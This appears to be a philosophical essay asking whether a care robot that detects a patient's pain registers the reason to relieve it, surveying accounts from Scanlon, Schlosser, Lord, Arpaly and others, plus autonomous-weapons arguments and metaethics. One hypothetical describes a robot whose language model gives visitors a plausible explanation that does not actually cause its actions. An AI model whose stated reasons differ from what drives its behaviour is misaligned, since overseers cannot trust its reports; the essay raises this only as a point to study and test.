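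### Could the robot detect the favouring too?

Defenders of the simple argument can still appeal to moral perception. They can say that if the nurse sees that the pain calls for relief, a robot as perceptive as she is would see it too.

Werner offers some support for this. Esther sees Lenny berating Mary, who is crying, and immediately believes that what he is doing is wrong. Werner argues that her experience could plausibly meet the usual conditions for perceptual awareness. The situation looks wrong to her, its morally relevant features stand out from the background, and she can think "*that* is wrong" about what she sees. These are Chudnoff's conditions, but he thinks moral perception fails to meet them. When Joan sees the woman standing on the subway, he says, she is aware of the discomfort. But part of what makes it true that Joan should offer her seat is a duty to help others that nothing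 else in the situation overrides, and she can't see that, just as nobody can see the law that makes it illegal to park by a hydrant.

Väyrynen accepts that things often strike people as wrong in an instant but explains this differently. On this view, people perceive the ordinary features and then, because of their moral beliefs and training, move to the moral judgement by habit, often without noticing. Scientists similarly talk of seeing a proton when what they see is a vapour trail in a cloud chamber. A camera could record the trail as sharply as a scientist's eyes do without identifying anything as a proton. The comparison helps the objector by showing how two systems could take in the same scene but differ in what they recognise in it. But it doesn't suggest that machines can't take the extra step, since software attached to the camera could identify the particle from its trail.

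The objection that moral properties cannot cause perceptions seems to apply to favouring too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin McBrayer's reply on behalf of moral perception in general. He says the critics really want the connection between people's beliefs and the moral facts not to be an accident. Given supervenience, someone who perceives the right natural facts has a non-accidental connection to the moral ones. If this reply works for moral facts, something like it may work for reasons.

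Suppose that it does, and that engineers install a green light in the logging robot. The light comes on exactly when there is a reason to give this patient the drug. Whether it comes on depends on the dose she had an hour ago, her son's visit and whatever else is relevant. By the definition of detection, the robot now detects the normative fact itself. It writes "green, 21:40" in the file, under the entry for the pain.

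This robot seems no closer to registering the reason than before. The objector can repeat step 3 about the green light, since a system can be in a state that varies with the favouring without taking anything to count in favour of anything. So if detecting is only being in states that vary with the facts, adding favouring to what a robot detects doesn't answer the objection.

The green light may also be unnecessary. A robot that uses its pain reading to decide what to do can count the pain in favour of the drug without a separate state that represents the fact that it counts in favour. Similarly, a native speaker of English will say "she walks" and correct "she walk", but may be unable to state the rule about verb endings. If her competence doesn't require her to represent the rule, the nurse's competence may not require her to represent the fact that the pain counts in favour of the drug.

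### The stranger who calls out

New Philosopher's *Seeing the good* gives the example of a wallet that falls silently out of someone's pocket, and the person behind immediately calls out. It suggests that people usually see what must be done without consciously deliberating. If step 2 required the thought "this counts in favour of calling out", the stranger would probably fail it, as would the nurse for much of her shift and a toddler who offers a biscuit to a crying friend. It would be strange to deny that these people register reasons, since they are the clearest examples of people who do.

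An objector could answer that the thought occurs but passes too quickly to notice, as Väyrynen's habitual steps do. This would let the objector count the stranger as aware of the reason, but it could also weaken the case against robots. If quick, unnoticed processing counts as awareness in a person, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't count in a machine.

The other option is to relax step 2, so that the stranger has to respond to the falling wallet as something that bears on what to do but doesn't have to think about reasons. There are signs that she responds this way. She would have kept quiet if she had seen the owner throw the wallet away. She might have run after him if he had been wearing headphones. If someone asked why she had shouted, she would mention the wallet.

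This is a sensible requirement, but a robot could show all the same signs. The objector could also require an explicit thought about reasons, but that would exclude the stranger without necessarily excluding the robot, which might have such thoughts, or at least produce the sentences, more readily than she does. Requiring a feeling of concern might exclude the robot, but then the objector has to explain why the stranger needed to feel anything to take in that the wallet was a reason to shout.

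### The sociopathic soldier

Some critics think machines fail even a modest requirement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is a version of the argument that machines with explicit moral rules will eventually go wrong. The other is meant to apply even if the machine makes no mistakes. Acting for the right reasons requires taking something as a reason, whether that means having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason or finding that a consideration strikes one as important. They say artificial intelligence can do neither, so such a weapon would never pick its targets for the right reasons, however well it picked them.

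To show why this matters, Purves and colleagues compare the weapon with a sociopathic soldier. He may follow every order and every rule of war, but he never treats the fact that an action will kill somebody as a reason against it. They assume for the comparison that sociopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, though they acknowledge evidence that sociopaths recognise moral facts and just don't care. Armies end up with a few sociopaths because it is hard to screen them out, which Purves and colleagues consider regrettable but perhaps unavoidable. They think that deliberately sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight would be much worse, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be similar.

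Purves and colleagues accept an odd consequence of this view. An ordinary landmine blows up whoever steps on it. A landmine with better sensors might spare civilians, but it would face an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because it would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons. They think fewer civilian deaths could outweigh this objection, so they don't conclude that armies should stick to ordinary landmines. But on their view, improving what a machine can detect does nothing by itself to make it act for reasons, and may even open it to the objection.

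The example of the soldier is good evidence that people care whether those who kill register moral reasons. It gives much less support to the claim that machines register no reasons at all. A sociopath takes plenty of things as reasons, including his pay, the cold and the risk of a court martial. Semler gives a milder example of a man who misses the moral reason not to tell a sexist joke and refrains only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. To show that a machine takes *nothing* as a reason, Purves and colleagues need their claim that it can't have the relevant attitudes, and the comparison with the soldier doesn't support that claim.

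They also had in mind a limited kind of machine, a weapon that is sophisticated at choosing targets but can't play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation. Such a machine may well have nothing resembling an attitude about reasons, but it doesn't follow that a machine with much broader abilities would also lack one. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and claims that current language models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. A 2015 argument about targeting systems can't settle that claim, which depends on evidence about current language models.

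The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* says that, to be useful to armies, a robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, as human soldiers do, and respond appropriately when people blame it. Telling combatants from noncombatants is only detection, and the improved landmine can do it. A robot that changed how it weighed civilian lives after people blamed it for a death would be doing more than sorting targets. But this change might not show that the robot was aware of the reason to spare civilians, since even a sociopath may behave better after a reprimand just to avoid another one.

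### What "the same detection capacities" includes

One premise of the simple argument is that the robot has the same detection capacities as humans. On a narrow reading, these are capacities to enter states that vary reliably with features such as pain, a wet floor or its being Anna's turn. Engineers could test for them by comparing what the robot and the nurse detect in the same patients. A robot might well pass, but the logging robot would pass too, so on this reading the capacities may not extend to registering reasons.

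The capacity to detect things can also be read widely, so that it includes the nurse's seeing the patient's pain as calling for relief. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell treats a virtuous person's sensitivity to what situations require as a sort of perceptual capacity, so that a kind person sees things that others miss. If the robot has the same capacity as the nurse, it registers the reason. But good sensors aren't enough to show that it has this capacity, because the capacity includes the awareness that the objector says is missing.

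Objectors often say that the robot detects everything a human detects and still isn't aware of the reason. On the wide reading, this is also a problem for them, because human detection already includes that awareness and their claim contradicts itself. The objection only makes sense if "detects" has its narrow meaning.

A defender could take a middle position that includes the nurse's learned ways of sorting patients but not her decisions about what to do. The green light is a problem for this position, because it sorts patients perfectly and the robot that carries it still only keeps a file. The defender might reply that people sort differently. The nurse learned to recognise a patient who needs somebody now by going to such patients, and recognising one may already involve starting to get up. If so, people's capacity to detect need can't be separated from their readiness to treat it as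 a reason. But then an engineer who taught a robot to reproduce the nurse's labels would have copied only part of what she does when she looks at a patient. To find out whether the robot had the rest, the engineer would have to see how it chose between actions, including when the patient's wishes changed.

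## What it takes to be aware of a reason

Anyone who says that the robot detects the pain but isn't aware of the reason has to explain what this awareness is. Philosophers of action offer several accounts, developed mostly with people in mind, that differ in how much thinking about reasons they require. On the most demanding account, the nurse must believe, on reflection, that the pain is a reason. On the least demanding, she can respond to the pain as a reason while sincerely denying that it is one.

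### Believing that it is a reason

Scanlon's account is the most demanding. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser describes it as having two stages. Something first seems to a person to be a reason, and she takes it as one only when, after some reflection, she comes to believe that it is one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a similar attitude in mind when they denied that autonomous weapons act for the right reasons.

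Scanlon's account explains well why people can have a thought and reject it. Near the end of a shift, it occurs to the nurse that giving Mr Hale his sleeping pill early would get her a quiet hour. This strikes her as a point in favour, but she dismisses it. If she later gives him the pill because he can't sleep, the quiet hour isn't her reason. Scanlon's explanation is that she never came to believe it was a good one.

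But people also take things as reasons without reflecting. The stranger who calls out when a wallet falls has probably never considered whether falling wallets give her reasons. Schlosser adds that some reasons are so ingrained by upbringing that people never examine them, and that children take things as reasons long before they have considered beliefs about reasons.

A weaker account would require only that the stranger be ready to agree, if asked, that the falling wallet is a reason to shout. Schlosser objects with the example of George, who picked up racist attitudes as a child. George would still agree to certain racist claims if he didn't stop to think, but he rejects them whenever he thinks about them, and he never acts in the light of them. So readiness to agree isn't enough. Requiring the belief to be in the stranger's mind as she shouts doesn't help either, since people mostly reason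 *with* reasons and seldom about them.

### The regress

Accounts that require a belief about reasons face another difficulty. Suppose the patient's pain does nothing to guide the nurse until she adds the belief that it counts in favour of the painkiller. She might hold that belief without being guided by it too. The logging robot could write "pain: 7" in its file, then "pain of 7 counts in favour of the painkiller" on the next line, and do nothing more until the next reading. To act on the second line, it would apparently need to add a third, that the second bears on what to do, but it could also record the third without acting on it.

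Lewis Carroll told a story with this structure in 1895. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion that follows from premises it already accepts. The Tortoise has him write down, as another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. It accepts this premise too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can't get it to do so by adding more premises.

Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, thinks the belief account can avoid the regress. The regress starts only when the Tortoise treats the rule of inference as one more premise. A belief in the rule might instead work in the background, enabling a person to apply the rule.

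This reply is fair, but if the nurse's belief works in the background, at some point she responds to the pain by going to the cupboard, without a further thought that she should. Even the most demanding account therefore has to include some responsiveness that doesn't consist in having beliefs about reasons. The belief might still be necessary, but engineers can't make the logging robot register reasons just by giving it more true sentences to store.

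### Salience, and being ready to justify

Mark Schroeder's account, as Schlosser reports it, does not require the belief. When the nurse thinks about giving the drug, certain considerations about how to get what she wants have a "certain kind of salience" for her, meaning that she finds herself thinking about them, and she takes these as reasons. This fits how deciding usually feels. Someone picking up an umbrella thinks about the clouds, not about the concept of a reason or even her desire to stay dry, though that desire makes the clouds stand out to her.

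Mr Hale's sleeping pill is a problem for this account. The quiet hour may come to mind every time the nurse picks up the bottle, and she wants one, but she doesn't take it as a reason. Schlosser makes the same point with George, who sometimes has racist thoughts while deciding what to do and dismisses them each time. The thoughts are salient, and they concern ways of promoting an end, but George sees no reason to pursue that end. Schlosser argues more generally that a reason to take the means depends on a reason to pursue the end. An account built from desires and beliefs about means must therefore explain how people come to see some ends as worth pursuing for their own sake.

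Schlosser's own account has five conditions. In the nurse's case, she takes the patient's pain as a reason to give the painkiller if:

1. It seems to her that the patient is in pain.
2. This inclines her to give the painkiller.
3. She is aware that it inclines her to do so.
4. She is ready to offer the pain as a reason when people discuss what justifies what.
5. Her readiness to offer it as a reason explains her inclination, and not by some fluke.

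The third condition only requires her to notice what the pain is pushing her to do, because Schlosser doubts that anyone could be aware of one thing's justifying another without using concepts. Often this just means that her attention goes to the cupboard. The fourth condition excludes the quiet hour, because she wouldn't offer that as a justification, even to herself. People who have never reflected on their reasons can still meet this condition, since children learn to give reasons through upbringing and imitation.

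Condition 5 is harder to check. Schlosser mentions that someone may cite a reason only because other people accept it, even though it plays no part in her own decisions. *Can affordances be reasons* cites psychological research suggesting that the reasons people give for what they did are often rationalisations made up afterwards. If that is right, people meet condition 5 less often than they think.

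A robot could easily fail it. Suppose engineers build the arm's controller first and later add a language model to answer visitors' questions. Whenever someone asks why the arm is holding out a pill, the model correctly answers, "She's in pain." But its readiness to give that answer doesn't explain why the arm moved. One could test for this by persuading the robot that the brief discomfort of a stretching exercise is no reason for a painkiller, then checking whether the arm stops offering one after stretching.

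The fourth condition also excludes every creature that can't take part in such discussions, including a toddler who hands a biscuit to a crying friend but can't justify anything yet. Schlosser suggests that young children and animals can be attracted to something without taking anything to count in its favour. That may be true of a baby reaching for a rattle, but it is harder to believe of the toddler, who wouldn't have handed over the biscuit if her friend had been laughing.

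### Knowing how to use a reason

Lord (2017), in *On The Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility*, objects to all accounts on which acting for the right reasons requires using normative concepts, or at least being able to. He thinks these accounts over-intellectualise what people do, and appeals to know-how instead. On this kind of view, the nurse is aware of the reason when she exercises her ability to use the pain as the reason it is. Similarly, a cyclist knows how to lean into a bend without a theory of bends.

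Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II*, which is about reasons for belief, sets out a view he shares with Lord. On this view, someone can treat a consideration as a reason without having the concept of a reason, in the same way that a cat can treat a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey. Treating a consideration as a reason is a matter of competence, meaning a disposition to succeed by some standard when the conditions are right. Success here only means conforming to a pattern of thought, and the pattern may be a bad one, just as someone can be good at a bad game. The view therefore allows for people who act on bad reasons.

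Two examples show why Lord and Sylvan require competence and not just a causal link. In the first, a neural malfunction causes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted to sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. In the second, whenever a gloomy man thinks "some food is good", he also thinks "so much food is bad". Neither man bases his second thought on his first, even though the gloomy man's habit is a regular part of his character. A robot that reached for the painkiller because of a loose wire would be like Wilt, and soldering the wire in place would make it more like the gloomy man.

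But Lord and Sylvan take competence as primitive rather than defining it in simpler terms, so their account gives limited help in deciding whether the robot has the competence or just a wired-in response. To decide, it is natural to look at the range of things the robot can do in response to pain. A nurse who knows how to use pain as a reason will try a heat pad when the drugs run out, and will put the drug away when the patient asks to stay awake for her son.

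### Huckleberry Finn

Some people may respond to a reason without even having know-how. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that people deserve moral praise for acting rightly when they act for the reasons that make the action right, whether or not they believe that these are moral reasons.

Believing one has a moral reason is not enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks killing is generally fine but killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. He does the right thing and believes it is right, but his reason is morally irrelevant.

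Her example on the other side is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is travelling down a river on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He decides that he ought to turn Jim in, gets a perfect opportunity, and finds that he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's time with Jim has given him a strong impression that Jim is a person just as he is, although he never thinks this through. To the extent that Huck is reluctant because Jim is a person, he acts for a moral reason, even though he doesn't believe he is doing right.

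Jonathan Bennett reads Huck as merely soft-hearted, a boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that if some purely atavistic mechanism moved Huck, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, he wouldn't be acting for a reason. A later episode in the novel supports her reading, because Huck acts when nobody is in chains in front of him. He writes a letter telling the owner where Jim is, remembers how Jim looked after him on the river, and tears the letter up.

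*Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology* (2012) replies that Huck may be blameless for not believing he should help Jim and still not deserve praise for helping him. But this dispute is about credit, and Huck could have registered the reason without deserving any.

Huck, however, believes that people should be loyal to their friends, and thinks that property rights outweigh loyalty in this case. So he may well believe that *something* counts in favour of helping Jim, even though he doesn't believe that he ought to help and has no idea that Jim's being a person is relevant. The example is therefore good evidence that registering a reason doesn't require a correct moral verdict, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require any sense that something counts in favour of acting.

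### Thermostats

If Huck can respond to a reason without thinking of it as one, perhaps a thermostat can too. It responds to the cold by turning on the heating, and the cold is a good reason to do that. Critics of undemanding accounts call this absurd and say the accounts count far too many things as responding to reasons.

*Can affordances be reasons* considers a similar worry about bacteria and sponges. Drawing on Fred Dretske, it answers that a creature acts for reasons of its own only if it can learn. An animal that repeats what worked and changes what didn't is in some sense evaluating its actions, whereas evolution has fixed most of what a bacterium does. This requirement excludes ordinary thermostats, but some thermostats learn to turn the heating down at eleven after their owners have done so every night for a week or two. The paper leaves open whether every kind of learning is enough,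 but presumably this kind should not count.

Another way to exclude thermostats is to require that the system can weigh one consideration against another. For Huck, Jim's humanity conflicts with the owner's supposed rights, and either could decide what he does. An ordinary thermostat has nothing to weigh against the cold. A care robot that weighed the patient's pain against her wish to stay awake would meet this requirement, but so would a heating controller that weighed warmth against the price of electricity. A defender could accept this and say that awareness of reasons comes in degrees, and that the heating controller has very little of it. That view is not absurd, but it means that the care robot might also have very little.

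### Responding to a reason as a reason

Silverstein describes a man with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and runs for the exit. The alarm is a reason to leave, and it makes him leave. But he doesn't respond to it *as* a reason, because the fact that it counts in favour of leaving plays no part in his panic. Thermostats seem to be in the same position. The obvious remedy is to require the man to represent the alarm as a reason, but this brings back the demanding accounts.

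Silverstein thinks this requirement can't be right in general. People sometimes know what they have most reason to do and still deliberate about what to do, so their deliberation must be about something else. He therefore looks for a way someone could respond to a reason's force without thinking of it as the force of a reason.

David Velleman suggests that an agent might respond to a reason's normative force by responding to some feature of it under a non-normative description. In the same way, Lois can have thoughts about Superman while thinking of him only as Clark Kent, because they are the same man. The feature Velleman proposes is the way a consideration would help to explain the action, and so make it intelligible.

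Silverstein points out that this works only if the feature and the normative force are one and the same. If they merely go together, like two people who always arrive at the same time, then responding to one isn't responding to the other. So anyone who takes this route needs a reductive account of reasons, on which a consideration's counting in favour of an action is identical to something describable in non-normative terms. Silverstein concludes that the following three claims can't all be true:

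- People sometimes act for a reason without seeing the action as justified.
- To act for a reason, one must respond to its apparent normative force.
- Normative force is irreducibly normative.

Silverstein gives up the third. Kieran Setiya gives up the second. In Setiya's example, a man runs out of his burning house while his family are still inside. When someone challenges him, he admits that the danger doesn't justify running away, but says it is still the reason he is running. Silverstein objects that this view separates the capacity to act for reasons from the capacity to respond to justifications, without explaining why every creature known to have the first also has the second. The objection is reasonable for people but much less persuasive for robots, since a machine might well be the first agent to have one capacity without the other.

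The argument also bears on the green light that comes on exactly when there is a reason to give the drug. Even if engineers connected the light to the robot's decisions, the robot would be responding to something that accompanies the favouring. By Silverstein's standard, that isn't enough unless what the light tracks is the favouring itself.

Lord and Sylvan could dispute the standard. Silverstein rejects the idea that reasons can move people who don't represent their force, because bad reasons have no force to move anyone. But competence can explain why people act on bad reasons, since a person can be competent at following a bad pattern. Silverstein could answer that following a pattern still isn't sensitivity to what makes anything a reason. It is hard to say who is right without knowing whether someone who uses information about a patient's pain in all the ways a good nurse does could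 still be missing something about the pain.

### Seeing what a situation affords

Some philosophers think perception is already directed towards action. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means a possibility for action that a situation offers a particular creature. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a fish. *Can affordances be reasons* argues that affordances may be facts about what a situation allows a particular creature to do, and so could be reasons.

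*Relations All the Way Down*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies the idea to pain. On its account, another person's pain affords helping, and people see it as calling for a response. They do not perceive the pain, represent it as bad, and then infer that they ought to help. They learn to see pain this way in early childhood from their caregivers, whose concern and disapproval shape what situations seem to call for before the child can reason about what is appropriate. The abstract describes the project as exploratory.

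This would explain the toddler with the biscuit better than Schlosser's account does. Many animals could also act for reasons of their own. *Can affordances be reasons* borrows Arruda and Povinelli's example of a footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender. He doesn't explicitly endorse a reason for going left, but he acts for one because of dispositions he has acquired in practice. An animal that has learned to hunt has such dispositions too. Its reasons need not be moral, and the paper says it makes little sense to credit a lion with a moral reason to spare cubs.

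A situation affords far more actions than it gives reason to perform. The patient's sore side affords both a gentle touch and a hard poke. A robot that detected every affordance in the room would have a long list of possible actions and no grounds for choosing between them. *Can affordances be reasons* recognises this problem and denies that it can be solved just by saying that some affordances prompt people to act. It notes that an American mailbox and a litter bin afford roughly the same movements, and that a person has to know about the postal system to use the right one for a letter. Seeing pain as calling for help involves seeing more than the possibility of helping, and the objector says the robot lacks this extra element.

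### Reasons for me

Reasons are reasons for somebody in particular. In an example from *Can affordances be reasons*, Peter's illness is a reason for his friend Adam to visit him but not for Bertha, who doesn't know him. Suppose Adam has lost his memory and finds a note saying that Peter is ill and that this is a reason for Adam to visit. He could believe the note and still not go until he realises that *he* is Adam. Philosophers call this a self-locating thought, meaning a thought about who one is, where one is or what time it is now.

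The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose a central system sends every robot a message that the patient in bed four is in pain and that unit 7 is next to her with the painkiller. If nothing in unit 7 connects the name "unit 7" with its own arm, it will have all the relevant information but treat it as a reason for some other machine to act. Better sensors wouldn't necessarily help. Even a map that showed every robot on the ward in perfect detail would still need a "you are here" marker for the robot reading it.

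Yet cats chase mice without any obvious thoughts about themselves. A cat's view is already arranged around it, with the mouse to the left and close, and its decisions move only its own paws. A robot with a camera on its head and a controller wired to a single arm might also get by without representing which robot it is. Self-locating thought matters more when information is impersonal, as in the message, or when the reason depends on something the agent did. If unit 7 told the patient it would be back at nine, then at nine it has to know that it was the one who promised.

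### The surprise party

A person can also have a reason that awareness would destroy. In *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, Sinclair (2016) discusses an example of Schroeder's. Nate loves successful surprise parties in his honour and can't stand unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him in the living room, which gives him a reason to go in. But if he finds out about the party, it will no longer surprise him, and he will lose that reason. So a person can have a reason without being aware of it, and sharper hearing could take away Nate's reason by revealing the party.

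The example seems to contradict Bernard Williams's claim that if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for them to do it for that reason. Sinclair defends Williams by adding a trustworthy friend, LeTrain, who tells Nate that he has a reason to go into the living room but not what it is. Nate believes LeTrain and goes in. Sinclair argues that Nate acts for the reason that there is a party, since he wouldn't have gone in if there were no party, and sound reasoning, some of it done by LeTrain, led from the party to his action.

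One might say instead that Nate's reason is LeTrain's advice. Sinclair replies that if Nate had found only a half-eaten pizza, he would have said there was no reason to come in after all. His statement would be false if the advice had been a reason. But this reply isn't decisive, because an opponent could say that Nate just means he had no *good* reason apart from the advice.

Sinclair also considers whether someone else could do all the reasoning. Tate enjoys aimless walks and coming across spider webs on them. Loco knows that there are webs in a nearby glade and that Tate drifts towards well-lit paths, so he lights the path to the glade, and Tate wanders in. Sinclair thinks it isn't obvious that Tate *doesn't* act for the reason that there are webs there. If Tate does act for that reason, then a robot that hands over a painkiller because an engineer ran a cable to its arm might also act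 for the reason the engineer had in mind, assuming it acts at all. Acting for a reason would then be very poor evidence that the agent itself is aware of one.

If it had a friend like LeTrain, the robot could also be aware that there is a reason without detecting what provides it. Suppose its pain sensors fail and a nurse tells it that there is a reason to give the drug to the patient in bed four. If the robot weighs her message when deciding what to do, it does more with the reason than the logging robot does, even though only the logging robot detects the pain.

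In *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, Way describes Lord as holding that what people ought to do depends on the reasons they possess. On this view, if Nate is completely unaware of a party, it doesn't help determine what he ought to do.

### The care robot under each account

The table assumes that the patient's pain is a reason for the care robot to give her the painkiller. The accounts set very different requirements for the robot, but its pain reading alone is not enough on any of them.

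| Account | What the robot would have to do or represent | Does detecting the pain supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Considered belief (Scanlon) | Reflect on whether the pain is a reason to give the drug, and come to believe that it is | No. The robot would also need beliefs about reasons, and would have to use them |
| Salience (Schroeder) | Have the relief of pain as an end, and have the pain come to the fore when it considers giving the drug | No. A reading can be accurate without having any special prominence |
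| Taking as a reason (Schlosser) | Be inclined to give the drug, register that inclination, and be ready to cite the pain as a justification, with that readiness explaining the inclination | Only the first condition, that the patient seems to be in pain |
| Competence (Lord and Sylvan) | Know how to use pain as a reason across many cases, with no need for the concept of a reason | No, though the robot needs detection to exercise the competence |
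| Response without the thought (Arpaly) | Act because of the patient's pain, through something better than a fixed reflex | No. The logging robot detects the pain and does nothing about it |
| Learned affordances (*Can affordances be reasons*) | Perceive that it can relieve the pain, and select that action because of what it has learned | No. Detecting the pain doesn't show what the robot can do about it, or which action to select |
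| Self-locating thought, as an addition to any of these | Connect the reason with its own position and its own arm | Sometimes, if its sensors and controls already centre on its own body |

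## How the answer changes with what reasons are

The nurse and the robot both detect the patient's pain, but the robot supposedly misses the normative fact that her pain counts in favour of giving her the painkiller. Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact this is, and some deny that it is strictly a fact. What the robot would have to do to register the reason depends partly on who is right.

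### If facts about reasons are natural facts

Reductive naturalists hold that every normative fact is identical to some fact that can be stated without normative words. A simple version might identify the fact that the pain counts in favour of the painkiller with the fact that the painkiller would probably reduce the patient's suffering. The normative fact would then be an ordinary medical one, and a well-equipped robot could detect it. Besides reading the patient's pain, the robot would have to predict what the tablets in the cupboard would do, because the pain reading is the same whether they are morphine or vitamins.

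Even if its prediction were perfect, the robot could detect that the drug would reduce the patient's suffering without recognising this as a reason. People similarly detected H2O for thousands of years without recognising it as H2O, until chemists discovered what water was. The robot might send its prediction to the hospital pharmacy, which uses such figures to decide how much to order, and never use it to choose what to do itself. If the simple reduction is true, the robot has then detected the normative fact, but it hasn't taken anything to bear on what to do.

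So a reduction wouldn't make the simple argument work, but it would make the robot's task easier. If Silverstein is right, an agent that responds to some natural feature responds to a reason's force only if the feature and the force are identical. If a reduction is true, they are identical, so a robot that gave weight to the predicted relief when choosing what to do could be responding to the reason's force, even if it had no concept of a reason.

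Some naturalists don't expect a neat reduction. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, describe Cornell realism, the view that natural facts constitute moral facts as they constitute psychological and historical ones. A machine could record every movement in Paris on 14 July 1789 and still have to work out that a revolution was starting. Similarly, a robot might record every natural fact on the ward and still have to work out which of them amounted to a reason. Klincewicz and Frank point out that engineers have no agreed method for doing this. A machine without one might confidently recommend that a hospital give a liver to the wrong patient.

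### If reasons depend on desires

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, describes planning a long drive to Scotland on Christmas Day. Only a few petrol stations will be open, their food isn't very nice, and the chicken in his fridge will go off before he gets back. He likes chicken, so he should make some chicken sandwiches. A vegetarian looking into the same fridge would see the same chicken but wouldn't have his reason to make the sandwiches.

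Some philosophers, often called Humeans, think all reasons work like this. On a simple version of their view, a consideration is a reason for someone to act only if acting would promote something that person wants. The simple argument then fails in a new way. The robot may detect everything the nurse detects and still not register the same reasons, because it may not have the same reasons. If it wants nothing, the patient's pain gives it no reason to do anything. It might work out that the pain is a reason for the nurse, who wants her patients to be comfortable, and remind her to bring the drug. But it would have no reason of its own to register, so it would not be overlooking one.

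Engineers could give the robot the goal of relieving pain, but not every goal resembles a desire closely enough to provide reasons. Lenman contrasts Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who has a brute impulse to turn on a radio, with Albert, who turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B Minor. Albert loves the piece, has nothing else to do for the next hour, and thinks music of this kind belongs in a good life. He has thousands of desires and can criticise each in the light of the others. A robot whose only instruction is to lower pain readings resembles Radio Man. A robot that held back the drug so that the patient could say goodbye to her son, then looked for another way to make her comfortable, would be a little more like Albert.

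On the Humean view, if engineers deleted the robot's goal of relieving pain, they would also delete its reason to relieve pain, and a nurse who stopped caring about her patients would lose hers. But many people think the patient's pain is a reason for the nurse whether she cares or not. Bernard Williams, who tied reasons to an agent's existing motivations, thought one could call such a nurse callous or cruel but couldn't truthfully say she was ignoring a reason she had. Anyone who finds this unacceptable for the nurse will also doubt that the robot's reasons depend on the goals it has been given.

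Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard look for reasons in the standpoint of an agent who has to decide, rather than in whatever the agent happens to want. Korsgaard holds that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether they could endorse acting on it. The nurse's wish for a quiet hour would fail this test if she couldn't accept a general practice of sedating patients to get some peace. The robot would have to be able to examine its own inclinations in a similar way. Detecting the pain would not be enough, though nothing in the test as described here obviously excludes a machine.

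### If normative facts cause nothing

Non-naturalists think that normative facts are neither natural facts nor products of anyone's desires. David Enoch defends a robust version, on which these facts are irreducible, don't depend on people's attitudes, and cause nothing. The patient's pain causes groans and grimaces that the nurse can hear and see. But on Enoch's view, as Lenman points out, no sense can detect that the pain is a reason, so better cameras wouldn't enable the robot to detect it.

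This doesn't quite settle the matter against the robot, because a device can track something that has no effect on it. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both the fall and the storm. A pocket calculator gives the right answers even though numbers have no effect on it. Similarly, the green light that comes on when there is a reason to give the drug could track an irreducible normative fact if the natural features that determine what there is reason to do also control the light.

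The difficulty is knowing how to wire the light. The calculator's makers already knew arithmetic, but an engineer cannot check the green light against normative facts that have no effect on anything. The engineer has only people's beliefs about reasons to go by, so we need to ask why anyone should trust those beliefs.

Suppose a robot believes in Enoch's normative facts and wants to do whatever they favour. It then learns that its engineers copied its sense of what matters from a hospital's billing codes, which is why relieving pain seems less important to it than ordering a scan. It should stop trusting its priorities, because nothing connects billing codes with what there is reason to do. Thinking harder would only make those priorities more consistent. They could happen to be right, but the robot would have no grounds for believing that they are.

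The nurse seems to be in the same position. Her beliefs about reasons came from evolution, her upbringing and her culture, and if normative facts cause nothing, they influenced none of these. Lutz's *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* traces the problem to Sharon Street's argument about evolution and, further back, to a puzzle about how anyone can know facts about numbers. Hartry Field illustrated that puzzle by comparing mathematicians to someone whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing links this person to the village. We would need a good explanation before accepting that anyone's beliefs were so accurate.

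Enoch offers an explanation in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). It works like the barometer, with a third factor that accounts for both sides of the match:

1. Evolution has shaped people's dispositions to make normative judgements, and so has steered those judgements towards things that help creatures survive.
2. Survival, or something closely connected with it, is at least somewhat good.
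3. So people's normative beliefs will tend to match the normative facts, even though neither causes the other.

Evolution may have led people to think, for example, that injury is bad and that children need looking after, because groups who thought so left more descendants. If survival is good, these beliefs are roughly right. People can then correct them by comparing the beliefs with one another.

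Enoch concedes that a miracle remains, since evolution doesn't favour survival *because* survival is good. Still, a single coincidence is easier to accept than a separate one for every true belief about reasons. Lenman objects to Enoch's defence of step 2, which is that it is hard to deny. Creatures that evolved to value survival would find step 2 hard to deny whether or not it was true. The robot with the billing codes could likewise insist in its defence that the importance of scans is hard to deny.

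A realist can answer that some circularity is unavoidable, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. This is the best reply available, but the comparison with eyesight is not very close. People who trust their eyes can explain how light from a cup reaches the retina, and why creatures that saw cup-sized objects accurately would do better. Enoch can explain why people value survival, but he has no similar account of how the goodness of survival affects what they think.

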